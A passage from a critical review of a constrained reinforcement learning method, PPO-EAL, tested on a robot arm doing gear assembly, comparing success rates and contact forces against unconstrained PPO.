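### Gear assembly

Ding and colleagues tested PPO-EAL on a robot arm that had to place a gear on a shaft and turn it until the teeth engaged. They trained the policy in simulation, allowing contact force to exceed 15 newtons in at most 0.2 percent of samples. They varied the shaft's position and the controller's settings and added noise to position readings, then transferred the policy directly to the arm.

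Over 20 trials, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80 percent and unconstrained PPO in 30 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In successful trials, peak force averaged 53.4 newtons for PPO, 28.7 for PPO-EAL and 21.5 for the version with momentum. All three averages are well above 15 newtons. The constraint allows brief peaks above that level, but the paper does not report what share of the time the real arm spent above it, so it is unclear whether the robot met the constraint.

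PPO's reward contained no penalty for force, and no other constrained method ran on the arm. The trials therefore show the value of limiting contact force, but not that PPO-EAL limits it better than PPO-Lagrangian or P3O would. The limit also seems to have helped with the task, perhaps because a policy that presses gently can still search for the right position when the simulation is slightly wrong. In another 20 trials with the shaft outside the area used in training, PPO-EAL again succeeded about 80 percent of the time and PPO never did.
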